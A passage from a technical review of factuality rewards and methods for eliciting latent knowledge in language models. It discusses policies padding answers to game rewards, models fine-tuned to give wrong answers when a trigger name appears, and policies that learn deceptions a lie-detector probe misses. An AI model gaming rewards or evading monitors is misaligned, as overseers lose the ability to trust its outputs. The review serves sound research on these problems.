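Chen and colleagues also trained a version with DPO. Its precision was nearly the same, at 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. They attribute the difference to both the new reward and the use of answers sampled during training. The reward seems to have mattered more. They chose the DPO pairs by precision without considering relevance, so the fairest comparison is with the accuracy-only version in the table, which had a win rate of 43.5%, or 5.7 points higher. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate by another 10.9 points.

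All of these measurements come from automatic judges. Chen and colleagues tested the final model with the original VeriScore instead of their faster version, and with GPT-4o instead of the small judge used in training. This makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned the quirks of one model. But both versions of VeriScore split answers into claims and search Google in much the same way, so they may make the same mistakes. Nobody checked a sample of the answers by hand.

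### How much weight relevance needs

Even with a relevance term, a padded answer can earn a higher reward than a focused one. This invented example uses $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the values used for the main model. The focused answer has 10 claims, 8 of them supported, and the judge prefers it to the reference. The padded answer has 40 claims, 36 of them supported, and the judge prefers the reference.

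| Answer | $F/(T+1)$ | Total with $\mu = 0.1$ | Total with $\mu = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 8/11 = 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Padded | 36/41 = 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With $\mu$ at 0.1, the padded answer gets a higher reward. The accuracy terms differ by 0.15, so $\mu$ must exceed 0.15 for the focused answer to score higher.

This assumes a perfectly consistent judge. If the judge preferred the focused answer to the reference 80% of the time and the padded one 30% of the time, relevance would separate them by only $0.5\mu$ on average, so $\mu$ would have to exceed about 0.30.

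One possible reason 0.1 still worked in the experiment is that adding a little filler lowers the reward. Suppose the policy starts with the focused answer and adds filler claims that are always true, and the judge detects the filler immediately. With six filler claims, the answer scores 14/17, or 0.824, slightly less than the 0.827 it scored without them. It needs a seventh to score higher than before. A policy that changes gradually may therefore never reach the longer answers that would score higher. This is only a guess, and longer training or a less sensitive judge could change the result.

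A larger $\mu$ gives more protection, but it also gives more influence to a judge that can't reliably check facts. At $\mu = 0.3$, a favorable verdict instead of an unfavorable one raises the reward as much as a 0.3 increase in the accuracy term.

Another solution would be to check relevance claim by claim. The program could count in $F$ only the supported claims that address the question, but keep every claim in $T$, as the human version of FActScore does. If only 9 of the padded answer's 36 supported claims were relevant, its accuracy term would fall to 9/41, or 0.22. But the relevance check would have to be better than SAFE's, because every useful claim it rejected by mistake would now lower the reward.

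### Separate reward models for each quality

Developers can also train a separate reward model for each quality. Wu and colleagues did this for relevance, factuality and completeness in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023).

A completeness reward differs from Chen and colleagues' detail term, which gives credit for any supported claim. Facts about immigration law don't make an answer about Leon Wildes more complete, so a good completeness model wouldn't reward them.

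Wu and colleagues found that the relevance and completeness rewards competed during training before reaching a balance. They suggest that relevance acts like precision and completeness like recall. For example, mentioning marathon runners makes an answer about vitamin C and colds more complete, but a strict relevance model may count it as a digression. The developer still has to decide how much each quality matters, but separate scores make that decision explicit.

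*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used separate reward terms to train a model to diagnose heart patients. The model got one point for a valid format, up to one for matching the recorded diagnoses, and up to two for reasoning that the patient's records or retrieved documents supported. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the score for correct diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5 and the score for support from 47.6 to 78.2. Scoring both the diagnosis and the reasoning matters because a model can reach the right diagnosis for reasons that the evidence contradicts. But the method requires recorded diagnoses to compare with.

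### Does a more accurate reward model help?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. They trained reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness and saved versions at many stages of training, with accuracy ranging from 64% to 77% for factuality and from 49% to 69% for relevance. They then used these versions to train three sizes of T5, an older Google language model.

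The evidence for this is weak. Three other reward models scored the policies, and they were only 70% to 78% accurate. If these models share errors with some of the training rewards, a policy can score well by learning those errors.

Choosing the "best" reward model is also a problem. Each result includes some luck, so when many moderately accurate versions are compared with a few highly accurate ones, the luckiest result will probably come from the larger group. Repeating the training with the same reward models would show whether the same ones perform best again.

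Their explanation also conflicts with their own measurements. They argue that the best reward models for relevance and factuality gave more varied scores, which encouraged the policy to explore. For factuality, though, the best reward model's scores varied less than those of the most accurate one.

A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. Accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't show how a reward model handles the answers a policy later learns to write. A fact-checker could label every claim about immigration law correctly and still reward the answer about Leon Wildes. Developers should therefore test a reward model on padded, evasive and very short answers as well as ordinary ones.

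### All-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes a binary reward that also uses retrieved evidence. An answer earns 1 if the checker finds no errors and 0 otherwise.

This removes the incentive to pad, because an answer with a false claim gets a reward of 0 no matter how many true claims it contains. The focused and padded answers from the earlier example would both get 0.

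However, a strict binary reward gives the same score to an answer with one mistake as to an answer with twenty. If each of an answer's 10 claims has an 80% chance of passing, independently of the others, the whole answer passes only about 11% of the time. In a group of four such answers, all four would fail 63% of the time. The model would learn nothing from those groups under GRPO, because all four scores would be equal. The binary reward also gives full marks to an answer that makes no claims, so developers need the drift penalty or another reward to keep answers informative.

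*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng et al., 2026) compared the binary reward with a continuous one from VeriScore. The table gives average $F_1@K$ scores on five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Continuous reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

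The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points. The choice of model matters far more, since both rewards added about 6.5 points to the Llama model and almost nothing to the two smaller Qwen models. Luo and colleagues ran these methods as baselines for their own, which scored higher on all four models, so they may have tuned the baselines less carefully than the inventors would have. Their measure also counts true filler as useful detail, so the comparison can't show whether the binary reward kept answers on topic.

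## Testing whether a model holds knowledge it does not use

A reward for accuracy mostly changes which answers a policy gives, because the policy trains on its own answers. It can learn to state a fact more often or to drop a doubtful claim, but it is unlikely to learn a fact that none of its answers contain. How much the reward can improve accuracy therefore depends on the model's held knowledge, meaning the facts that some test shows it can recognise or produce, even if it does not state them when asked normally.

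### The example of medical advice

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, gives the example of asking GPT-3 what to do about an illness. GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so it seemed capable of better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it tended to continue the prompt as a random internet user might. Certain prompts produced more helpful answers, which Cotra took as suggestive evidence that the model held useful knowledge it wasn't using.

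She contrasts this with Go, where a program can record who won and use the result to draw out a model's full ability. Health advice has no such signal, and raters who know less than the model may not recognise its best advice.

Sceptics reply that "knows" has no clear meaning for such a system. It could refer to the answer GPT-3 gives to a direct question, the better answer it may give after clever prompting, or the further information an expert could learn by studying thousands of its outputs. Such an expert might work out a drug's side effects from the way GPT-3 imitates patients' posts.

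GPT-3 may instead have learned only what people say about illness, not how to tell good advice from bad. In that case, training couldn't draw out the truth, because people would have to supply that distinction.

The sceptics are right that "knowledge" needs a definition. But researchers can test whether a model separates true answers from false ones, and the result may differ from fact to fact.

### Four tests

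Each of these tests gives a different definition of held knowledge:

1. The model states the fact when asked.
2. It states the fact in at least one of many sampled answers.
3. It ranks the correct answer above wrong ones, for example by giving it a higher probability.
4. A second program can read the correct answer from the model's activations.

Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing text. Each layer produces a list of several thousand of them for every token. Researchers usually read them with a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers and converts it into a probability, such as the probability that an answer is correct.

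Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, introduced a measure that allows a direct comparison between the third and fourth tests. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every wrong one and count the pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}$$

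Suppose a question has two correct answers, which are different wordings of the same fact, and three wrong ones. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the correct answer scores higher in five of them, $K$ is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The scores can come from any method. "External" scores use only the probabilities the model gives to words, such as the probability that it writes the answer, or that it replies "correct" when asked about that answer. The "internal" score comes from a linear probe. Gekhman and colleagues count knowledge as hidden when the internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than any external one.

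One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how Google's Gemma 2 9B scored six answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
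| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

If asked once, Gemma would probably answer "BMW". In 1,000 samples it sometimes answered "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked both correct answers above the incorrect ones but gave neither a probability above 50%. A perfect $K$ therefore means that the probe ranked the answers correctly, but a developer who accepted only answers with a probability above 50% would still reject both.

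### What the tests found

Gekhman and colleagues ran the tests on Gemma and two other open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used roughly 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. Each question has a single correct answer that is hard to guess. For each one, they sampled 1,000 answers, had another model grade them, and added the reference answer if it wasn't among them.

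The share of questions a model "knows" varies a great deal with the test. These are averages over the three models.

| Test | Questions passed |
|---|---|
| The model's standard answer is correct | 21.2% |
| At least one of 1,000 samples is correct | 44.3% |
| The probe gives its highest score to a correct answer, with the reference answer included | 32.0% |

The second figure includes lucky guesses, since a model that generates many names may eventually produce the right one. The third is a stricter measure because the probe has to pick the right answer out of all the candidates.

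In every combination of model and question type, the probe gave a higher average $K$ than the best external score. The average gap was 40% in relative terms, which could mean 0.7 against 0.5, for example. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama.

Some correct answers were almost impossible to get by sampling. For 9% of questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure fell to 7.2% if the model also had to give that answer a probability below 1%. Chance would seldom produce this ranking when there are many wrong answers; with 50, a random order would put the correct one first about 2% of the time.

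This limits what a developer can gain by sampling many answers and keeping the best. Using the probe to choose an answer raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 32.0% when the reference answer was always among the candidates. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, because it can't directly reward an answer that the policy never samples.

All three models are small by current standards, and the researchers asked each question in only one wording. The size of the gap may be quite different in larger models or for less obscure facts.

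### Can a probe add knowledge of its own?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its success might come from those examples instead of the model's knowledge. The simplest case is when the same facts appear in both the training and test sets. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that appeared in both. They also checked the marriage questions in reverse, because a probe that learns A is married to B also learns that B is married to A.

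A powerful probe can also work out answers itself. Suppose a model's activations record the two numbers in a sum, but the model can't add. A large enough probe could learn addition from its training examples and produce the right total. A linear probe is much less able to do this. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) suggests training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels as a check. If the probe learns those almost as well, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

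Probes can learn shortcuts too. Most of a model's correct answers are to easy questions, so a probe trained on answers to many different questions might learn to recognise easy questions instead of correct answers. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on pairs of answers to the same question. They chose questions that the model normally got right and sampled until it also gave a wrong answer.

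In these training pairs, the correct answer was always the model's standard one, so the probe could have learned to favour answers the model is likely to give. That can't explain the probe's results on correct answers that never came up in 1,000 samples, since the model gives them very low probability. It is harder to rule out that the probe gained something from learning what the database's names look like, because the correct training answers matched the database's wording exactly and the reference answers in the test came from the same database.

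### Asking the model to judge its own answers

Researchers can often learn more about what a model knows without reading its activations. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic models a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true. The probability that the larger models assigned to "True" was fairly well calibrated. It became more useful when the model first saw several of its own sampled answers to the same question.

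They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before seeing any proposed answer. These predictions carried over partly to new kinds of questions but were less well calibrated there.

In *Inside-Out*, asking the model to judge an answer worked better than the other external scores in every case. Llama's gap was small because it was comparatively good at judging answers it was unlikely to write. Some knowledge that appears hidden can therefore be found by asking the model to judge an answer after asking it to write one.

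However, the model's judgement is also an output, so training can distort it. A policy that gets more reward when it sounds confident might learn to call all its answers correct.

### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

A rater who learns that an answer is probably wrong still needs to find the mistake. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to write critiques that identify specific flaws in summaries of one aspect of a text. For example, when asked for the setting of a story about a king, a model described a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the story takes place in a video game.

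In the main experiment, raters looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. The critiques helped them find about 50% more flaws. Raters criticised 54% of the model's summaries when working alone and 78% with the critiques, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Raters who see many critiques might accept bad ones. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries that were misleading because of a deliberate flaw. Raters found that flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% with them. The summary writers considered 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the extra criticisms weren't noticeably worse. However, most of the additional flaws raters found were minor, and many were omissions, so counting them all overstates the gain in factual accuracy.

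The researchers then compared a model's ability to recognise a bad answer with its ability to explain what was wrong. They had the model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways:

- **Recognising:** the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, and they kept the one with the lower estimate.
- **Explaining:** the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged whether the criticism was valid and how serious it was, and they kept the summary with the less serious criticism.

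The first method picked better summaries, and its advantage stayed about the same in larger models. This suggests that the models could detect problems that they didn't mention in their critiques. The comparison may understate the gap, because a person helped with the second method.

Saunders and colleagues themselves raise a less interesting explanation, that a model might learn which writing styles tend to come with flaws and so recognise a bad summary without detecting the actual mistake. Results on artificial tasks were mixed, as recognising flaws worked better than explaining them on a logic puzzle but worse on six-digit addition and reading comprehension. On these tasks a program discarded invalid critiques, so a model could guess at a mistake without being penalised if it was wrong.

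### Looking for truth without labels

Labelled examples are hard to get when the facts are too difficult for people to judge. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth in a model's activations without labels. They paired a question such as "Does breaking a mirror bring bad luck?" with the answer "yes" in one version and "no" in another. Exactly one version is true, so the probabilities that each is true should add up to one.

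Let $p_+$ be the probability that the probe gives to the "yes" version and $p_-$ the probability it gives to the "no" version. The training loss is

$$\big(p_+ - (1-p_-)\big)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one. The second penalizes uncertainty, since otherwise the probe could give 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 also have a loss of 0.01, so someone still has to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true".

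Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged a model to answer wrongly.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) shows that a probe can minimize this loss by tracking a property other than truth. The property can be anything that a question either has or lacks, such as an even number of words. A probe that gives 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" for questions with the property, and the reverse for the others, has a loss of exactly zero. A linear probe can find such a pattern only if the activations represent it suitably, but the loss does not favor truth over other patterns that they do represent.

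Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text and found that the probe could predict Alice's opinion instead of the correct answer. A probe might also predict what most people believe, which would be particularly misleading for questions about superstitions.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

Researchers can test probes more reliably on a model known to hold the right answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer normally otherwise. If the models still represent the truth on Bob's prompts, a probe trained only on the normal prompts should keep tracking it there.

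Probes could usually identify the true answer even when the model's output was wrong, especially in the middle layers. The measure was how often a true statement scored higher than a false one. The models' own outputs did much worse on this measure when Bob's name appeared, and the best probe recovered 89% of the loss. It recovered 75% on questions harder than those in its training data.

This is good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one. But the researchers trained these models to give either a correct or a wrong answer depending on a name. A model that repeats a popular misconception may never have learned to distinguish it from the truth, so probes could work less well on ordinary errors.

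### Removing a falsehood from the activations

A probe can detect information that plays no part in the model's answer. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) did this with Minerva-7B, a model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text.

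The paper tested Minerva with prompts that presented 25 false statements in five ways. When the falsehood was assumed in the question, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", Minerva accepted it in 18 of the 25 cases. When the prompt stated the falsehood openly and then requested the truth, Minerva accepted it in only one to four cases, depending on the wording. The paper describes the final question as the same in every case, but a question about London's population is not a question about the capital, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

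For each of the 29 wrong answers, Davide and Collovà looked for the correct one using a "lens", a calculation that converts activations into scores for words. In 25 cases, the correct name was among the ten highest-scoring words in at least one of the later layers. This is a loose test, since "Paris" might score highly on a question about the capital of France just because the words often appear together.

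The researchers then removed the part of the activations for the false name, such as "London". Two people who didn't know which change had been made assessed the new answers. Minerva's answer became correct in 11 of the 25 cases and got worse in three. Removing a random part of the activations, or the part for an unrelated word or the correct name, corrected none. Blocking "London" makes that word harder to produce but doesn't guarantee that the right capital will replace it, so these results are better evidence of held knowledge than the lens scores alone.

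Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe on 64 other facts to tell prompts with true premises from prompts with false ones. The probe was most accurate at the tenth of 32 layers, where it reached 77%. Removing the direction it used corrected none of the 25 answers. They take this as proof that information can be readable in a model without controlling what the model writes.

That conclusion is plausible, but this is a weak test of it. They removed the probe's direction only in layers 19 to 29, where the probe was about 61% accurate, and not in the tenth layer. There is also no particular reason to expect that removing a signal that a premise is false would make the model correct the premise. A fairer test would strengthen that signal at the layer where the probe works best and check whether Minerva then rejects more false premises.

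## Using a reward to bring out knowledge the model holds

Since training can reinforce only the answers that a policy samples, it matters how often a correct one appears. If a correct answer has probability $p$ in each sample, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the policy gives a correct answer 2% of the time, that answer has an 18% chance of appearing in ten samples. If the policy gives it 0.05% of the time, the chance is about 0.5%. In the Volvo B58 example, Gemma gave "Volvo" a probability of 1.2%, so ten samples would include it about 11% of the time. They would almost never include "Volvo Buses".

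Training also raises the probability of rare answers more slowly. Suppose the probability of the correct answer is $p = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is a single adjustable number, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then $p$, and its slope with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. This slope is 0.0196 when $p$ is 2% and 0.0005 when $p$ is 0.05%, so training initially raises $z$ about 39 times more slowly for the rarer answer.

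A real policy is more flexible, because it uses the same parameters for every question. Rewarding correct answers to some questions could strengthen a general habit, such as answering like a reference book instead of an online forum, which could make rare correct answers to other questions more likely. Methods for bringing out knowledge a model holds mostly rely on this effect.

### Knowledge, caution or new facts

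A policy can become more accurate by stating known facts more often, abstaining when uncertain, or learning new facts from the reward.

Learning from the reward is easiest when there are few possible answers. Suppose a policy guesses at random on a yes/no question and gets a point only for "yes". After enough rounds it will always answer "yes", even if it did not know the answer at the start. Learning a birthday this way would take far longer, since only one guess in 365 earns the point. Researchers can rule out that the policy learned its answers from the reward by testing it on facts that did not come up in training.

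Separating caution from held knowledge requires counting correct answers as well as wrong ones. Here are invented results for 100 new questions.

| Policy | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% |
| After, with more caution | 36 | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| After, with more held knowledge in use | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% |

The last column is the same for both trained policies, but only one gives more correct answers than before. For long answers, the number of supported claims is the equivalent of the number of correct answers.

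### Schulman's argument for reinforcement learning

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued in a 2023 talk at Berkeley that training a model to imitate written answers teaches it to guess.

Suppose a person writes a sample answer giving the birthday of an obscure chemist, and the model has never learned that date. Training on many such examples teaches the model to answer birthday questions with a confident date, whether or not it knows one. If the writer instead puts "I don't know" where the model does know the answer, training teaches the model to withhold knowledge. To avoid both mistakes, the writer would have to know what this particular model knows. Copying answers from a stronger model causes the same problem, because the stronger model knows more.

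In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on whether the policy's own answers are right. If the policy's activations contain a signal of how likely an answer is to be right, the policy can learn to answer when that signal is strong and abstain when it is weak, without anyone having to list in advance which facts it has learned.

Kadavath and colleagues later found that large models can often predict whether they will answer correctly, which the argument requires. But reinforcement learning doesn't produce abstentions by itself. As with TruthRL, the benefit depends on how the developer scores "I don't know".

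The evidence on imitation is less clear. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, compared the open model Qwen2.5-14B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to imitate its larger R1 model. On LongFact, a set of questions that need long factual answers, the imitating version had higher factual precision, 76.0% against 68.5%, but a lower detail score (SAFE's $R_K$, with a target of 64 supported claims), 0.403 against 0.614. On two other sets of questions, its precision was higher on one and slightly lower on the other, and its detail score was lower on both.

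If imitation had mainly trained the model to guess, precision should have fallen more consistently. These results look more like a model leaving out facts it could have stated correctly. They are an imperfect test of Schulman's argument, though, because DeepSeek chose much of its training material to teach reasoning rather than obscure facts.

Schulman's argument is a good reason to train abstention with a reward. It is a weaker reason to expect the policy to state more facts, and it holds only if whoever assigns the reward can tell which answers are right.

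### Raters who are sometimes wrong

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center questioned that assumption in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They argue that if a model holds knowledge its raters lack, mistaken labels will favour saying what the raters believe over what is true.

Suppose a rater labels 100 statements as true or false. The rater gets 99 right but believes the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, and labels it true. The rule "say what is true" matches 99 of the labels, while "say what the rater believes" matches all 100.

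The training loss shows how much the one error matters. If each rule gives 99% probability to its own answer, a matching label costs $-\ln 0.99$, or 0.01, and a mismatch costs $-\ln 0.01$, or 4.61. The totals are

$$\text{truth: } 99(0.01) + 4.61 \approx 5.60 \qquad \text{rater's belief: } 100(0.01) \approx 1.01$$

Training therefore favours the rater's beliefs. The single wrong label is 99 times as likely under the rater-belief rule as under the truth rule, and a second such error would raise the factor to about 9,800.

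This applies only to errors that follow from what the rater believes. If the rater knows the truth about brains but clicks the wrong button, neither rule predicts the label, so the slip doesn't favour either one. Careful checking can remove slips and mistaken beliefs that are easy to correct, but not mistakes that no available rater would notice, which are the cases where the model's extra knowledge would be most useful.

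The model also may not always learn the rule that fits the training data better. Training starts from a pretrained model and usually stops long before the loss reaches its minimum, so the model can learn a rule it already represents well even if that rule fits a little worse. If truth is easier for the model to represent than one rater's mistakes, a few wrong labels may not matter. But a model trained on human writing probably represents common human beliefs very well too.

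### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the fallible rater. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples, including the ones it gets wrong.
2. Train a large pretrained model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do.

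They report the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that reproduced every one of its supervisor's errors would have a PGR of 0.

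The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another, large students typically recovered about half of the gap. The largest student recovered a median of about 25% when trained with the smallest supervisor.

Burns and colleagues raised that 25% to nearly 80% by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradict the labels. The term had little effect or reduced performance when the supervisor and student were close in size.

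The tasks required a choice between two labels, so abstaining can't explain the gains. Some of the improvement may come from averaging out scattered errors. But larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks, which suggests that abilities from pretraining mattered. This is good evidence that a flawed supervisor can bring out abilities it lacks.

The result was much weaker for reward modelling, the task closest to scoring accuracy and topicality. The models learned to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor wasn't much smaller than the student. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to models that surpass their raters.

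They also observed the imitation that *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* predicts. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once, as it increasingly learned its supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. A theoretical follow-up, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also concludes that the strong model should not be trained too much on weak labels.

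Larger students copied their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did, but this encouraging result may not carry over to human raters. Burns and colleagues point out that a large model may have no ready-made representation of a small model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour well and imitate human mistakes more easily. The experiment may therefore understate how often models would copy human errors. Burns and colleagues also measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train a policy against it.

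### Labels from the model itself

A developer could try to avoid raters' mistakes by doing without raters. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method in which a pretrained model labels its own training examples.

ICM looks for a set of labels that fit together. Suppose the examples are simple sums. If the model sees that "3 + 4 = 7" is labelled true and "5 + 5 = 8" false, it can easily predict that "2 + 2 = 4" should be labelled true. Random labels would give it no pattern to use. ICM measures this by hiding each label in turn and asking how much probability the model gives it when shown all the others. The score for a whole set of labels $D$ is

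$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other examples and labels}) - I(D)$$

where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label, $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Labelling both "5 + 5 = 8" and "5 + 5 = 10" true would be a contradiction. Without the second term, the model could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

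Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it adds an example with the label the model finds most likely and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It also sometimes keeps changes that lower the score, which helps it escape a bad start, but it does so less often as the search goes on.

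The researchers then fine-tuned models on the resulting labels. Llama 3.1 70B did about as well at marking proposed answers in *TruthfulQA* as correct or incorrect as it did when trained on the correct labels. The 8B version did moderately worse. ICM also matched correct labels on checking solutions to school mathematics problems. It reached 80% accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for people.

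As in the weak-to-strong experiments, the models had to choose a label and couldn't gain by abstaining. The training also used no outside labels, so the results are strong evidence that the models were using knowledge they already held. However, the models may have seen the published *TruthfulQA* questions and answers during pretraining. They would still be using knowledge they held, but their *TruthfulQA* results would be weak evidence about questions nobody has published answers to.

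Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, labelled 6,000 pairs of answers according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained an initial reward model on these labels, used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 pairs, and trained the final reward model on the resulting labels. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels for the same data.

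They then trained two assistants from the pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one with each reward model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons against the human-supervised one. The version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic released, which was trained for much longer and on more data, won 92% against the human-supervised assistant.

This shows that self-generated labels can support a full training run, but not that the assistant became more accurate. The reward model used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the comparisons on overall quality, so an assistant could win by giving more helpful, more cautious or better written answers.

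ICM can only find distinctions that are already natural to the model. To show this, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing. Accuracy is probably natural enough to a large model, but a developer's particular rules for staying on topic may not be. For example, people would still have to specify whether correcting a false premise counts as answering the question.

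The most coherent set of labels may also not be the true one, since popular misconceptions are fairly coherent. The result on *TruthfulQA* is reassuring, but it covers only misconceptions that people have already identified.

### Using a truth probe as the reward

Another option is to score answers with a probe that predicts from a model's activations whether they are true. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models*, a Cambridge dissertation (Macijauskas, 2023), examines this approach.

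The reward model inserted the policy's answer into a prompt that asked whether the text was truthful. It added "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, ran both through a question-answering model called UnifiedQA, and applied a linear probe to the difference between their activations. The output was a reward between 0 and 1.

The policies were two versions of Vicuna, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. They were trained on QNLI, a test of whether a model can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question. After at most 8,192 training examples, accuracy on held-out examples rose from 58.3% to 81.2% for one version and from 69.0% to 87.0% for the other.

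The reward brought in outside information about the task, although the dissertation's title suggests that it drew out the policy's own knowledge. The probe read a different model, UnifiedQA, and had trained on 10,000 correct labels. UnifiedQA had also trained on the reading questions from which QNLI was made. Vicuna improved so quickly that it could probably already read well enough to do the task, but the experiment can't separate that ability from what it learned through the reward. Caution doesn't explain the improvement, because the only acceptable answers were "yes" and "no". Accuracy on *TruthfulQA* rose by only about 1.5 percentage points.

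Probes trained without labels failed. On QNLI, one ranked a true statement above a false one 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The probe trained with labels did so 94% of the time, but it was unreliable on unfamiliar text. It gave very high scores to some answers that were neither "yes" nor "no", so Macijauskas had to assign them a reward of −1 by hand.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) examines whether a policy will learn to write falsehoods that a probe misses. Using 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers, Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help simulated raters label the rest. The raters penalised lies that the probe caught, but when it missed a lie, they preferred the lie to the truth about 73% of the time.

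The trained policies either became mostly honest or learned to give deceptive answers that the probe didn't flag, depending on the probe's accuracy, how freely the policy explored and the strength of the drift penalty. Cundy and Gleave recommend that developers who use probes in training anyway choose one that catches more than 90% of lies, apply a strong drift penalty and keep a separate monitor that plays no part in training.

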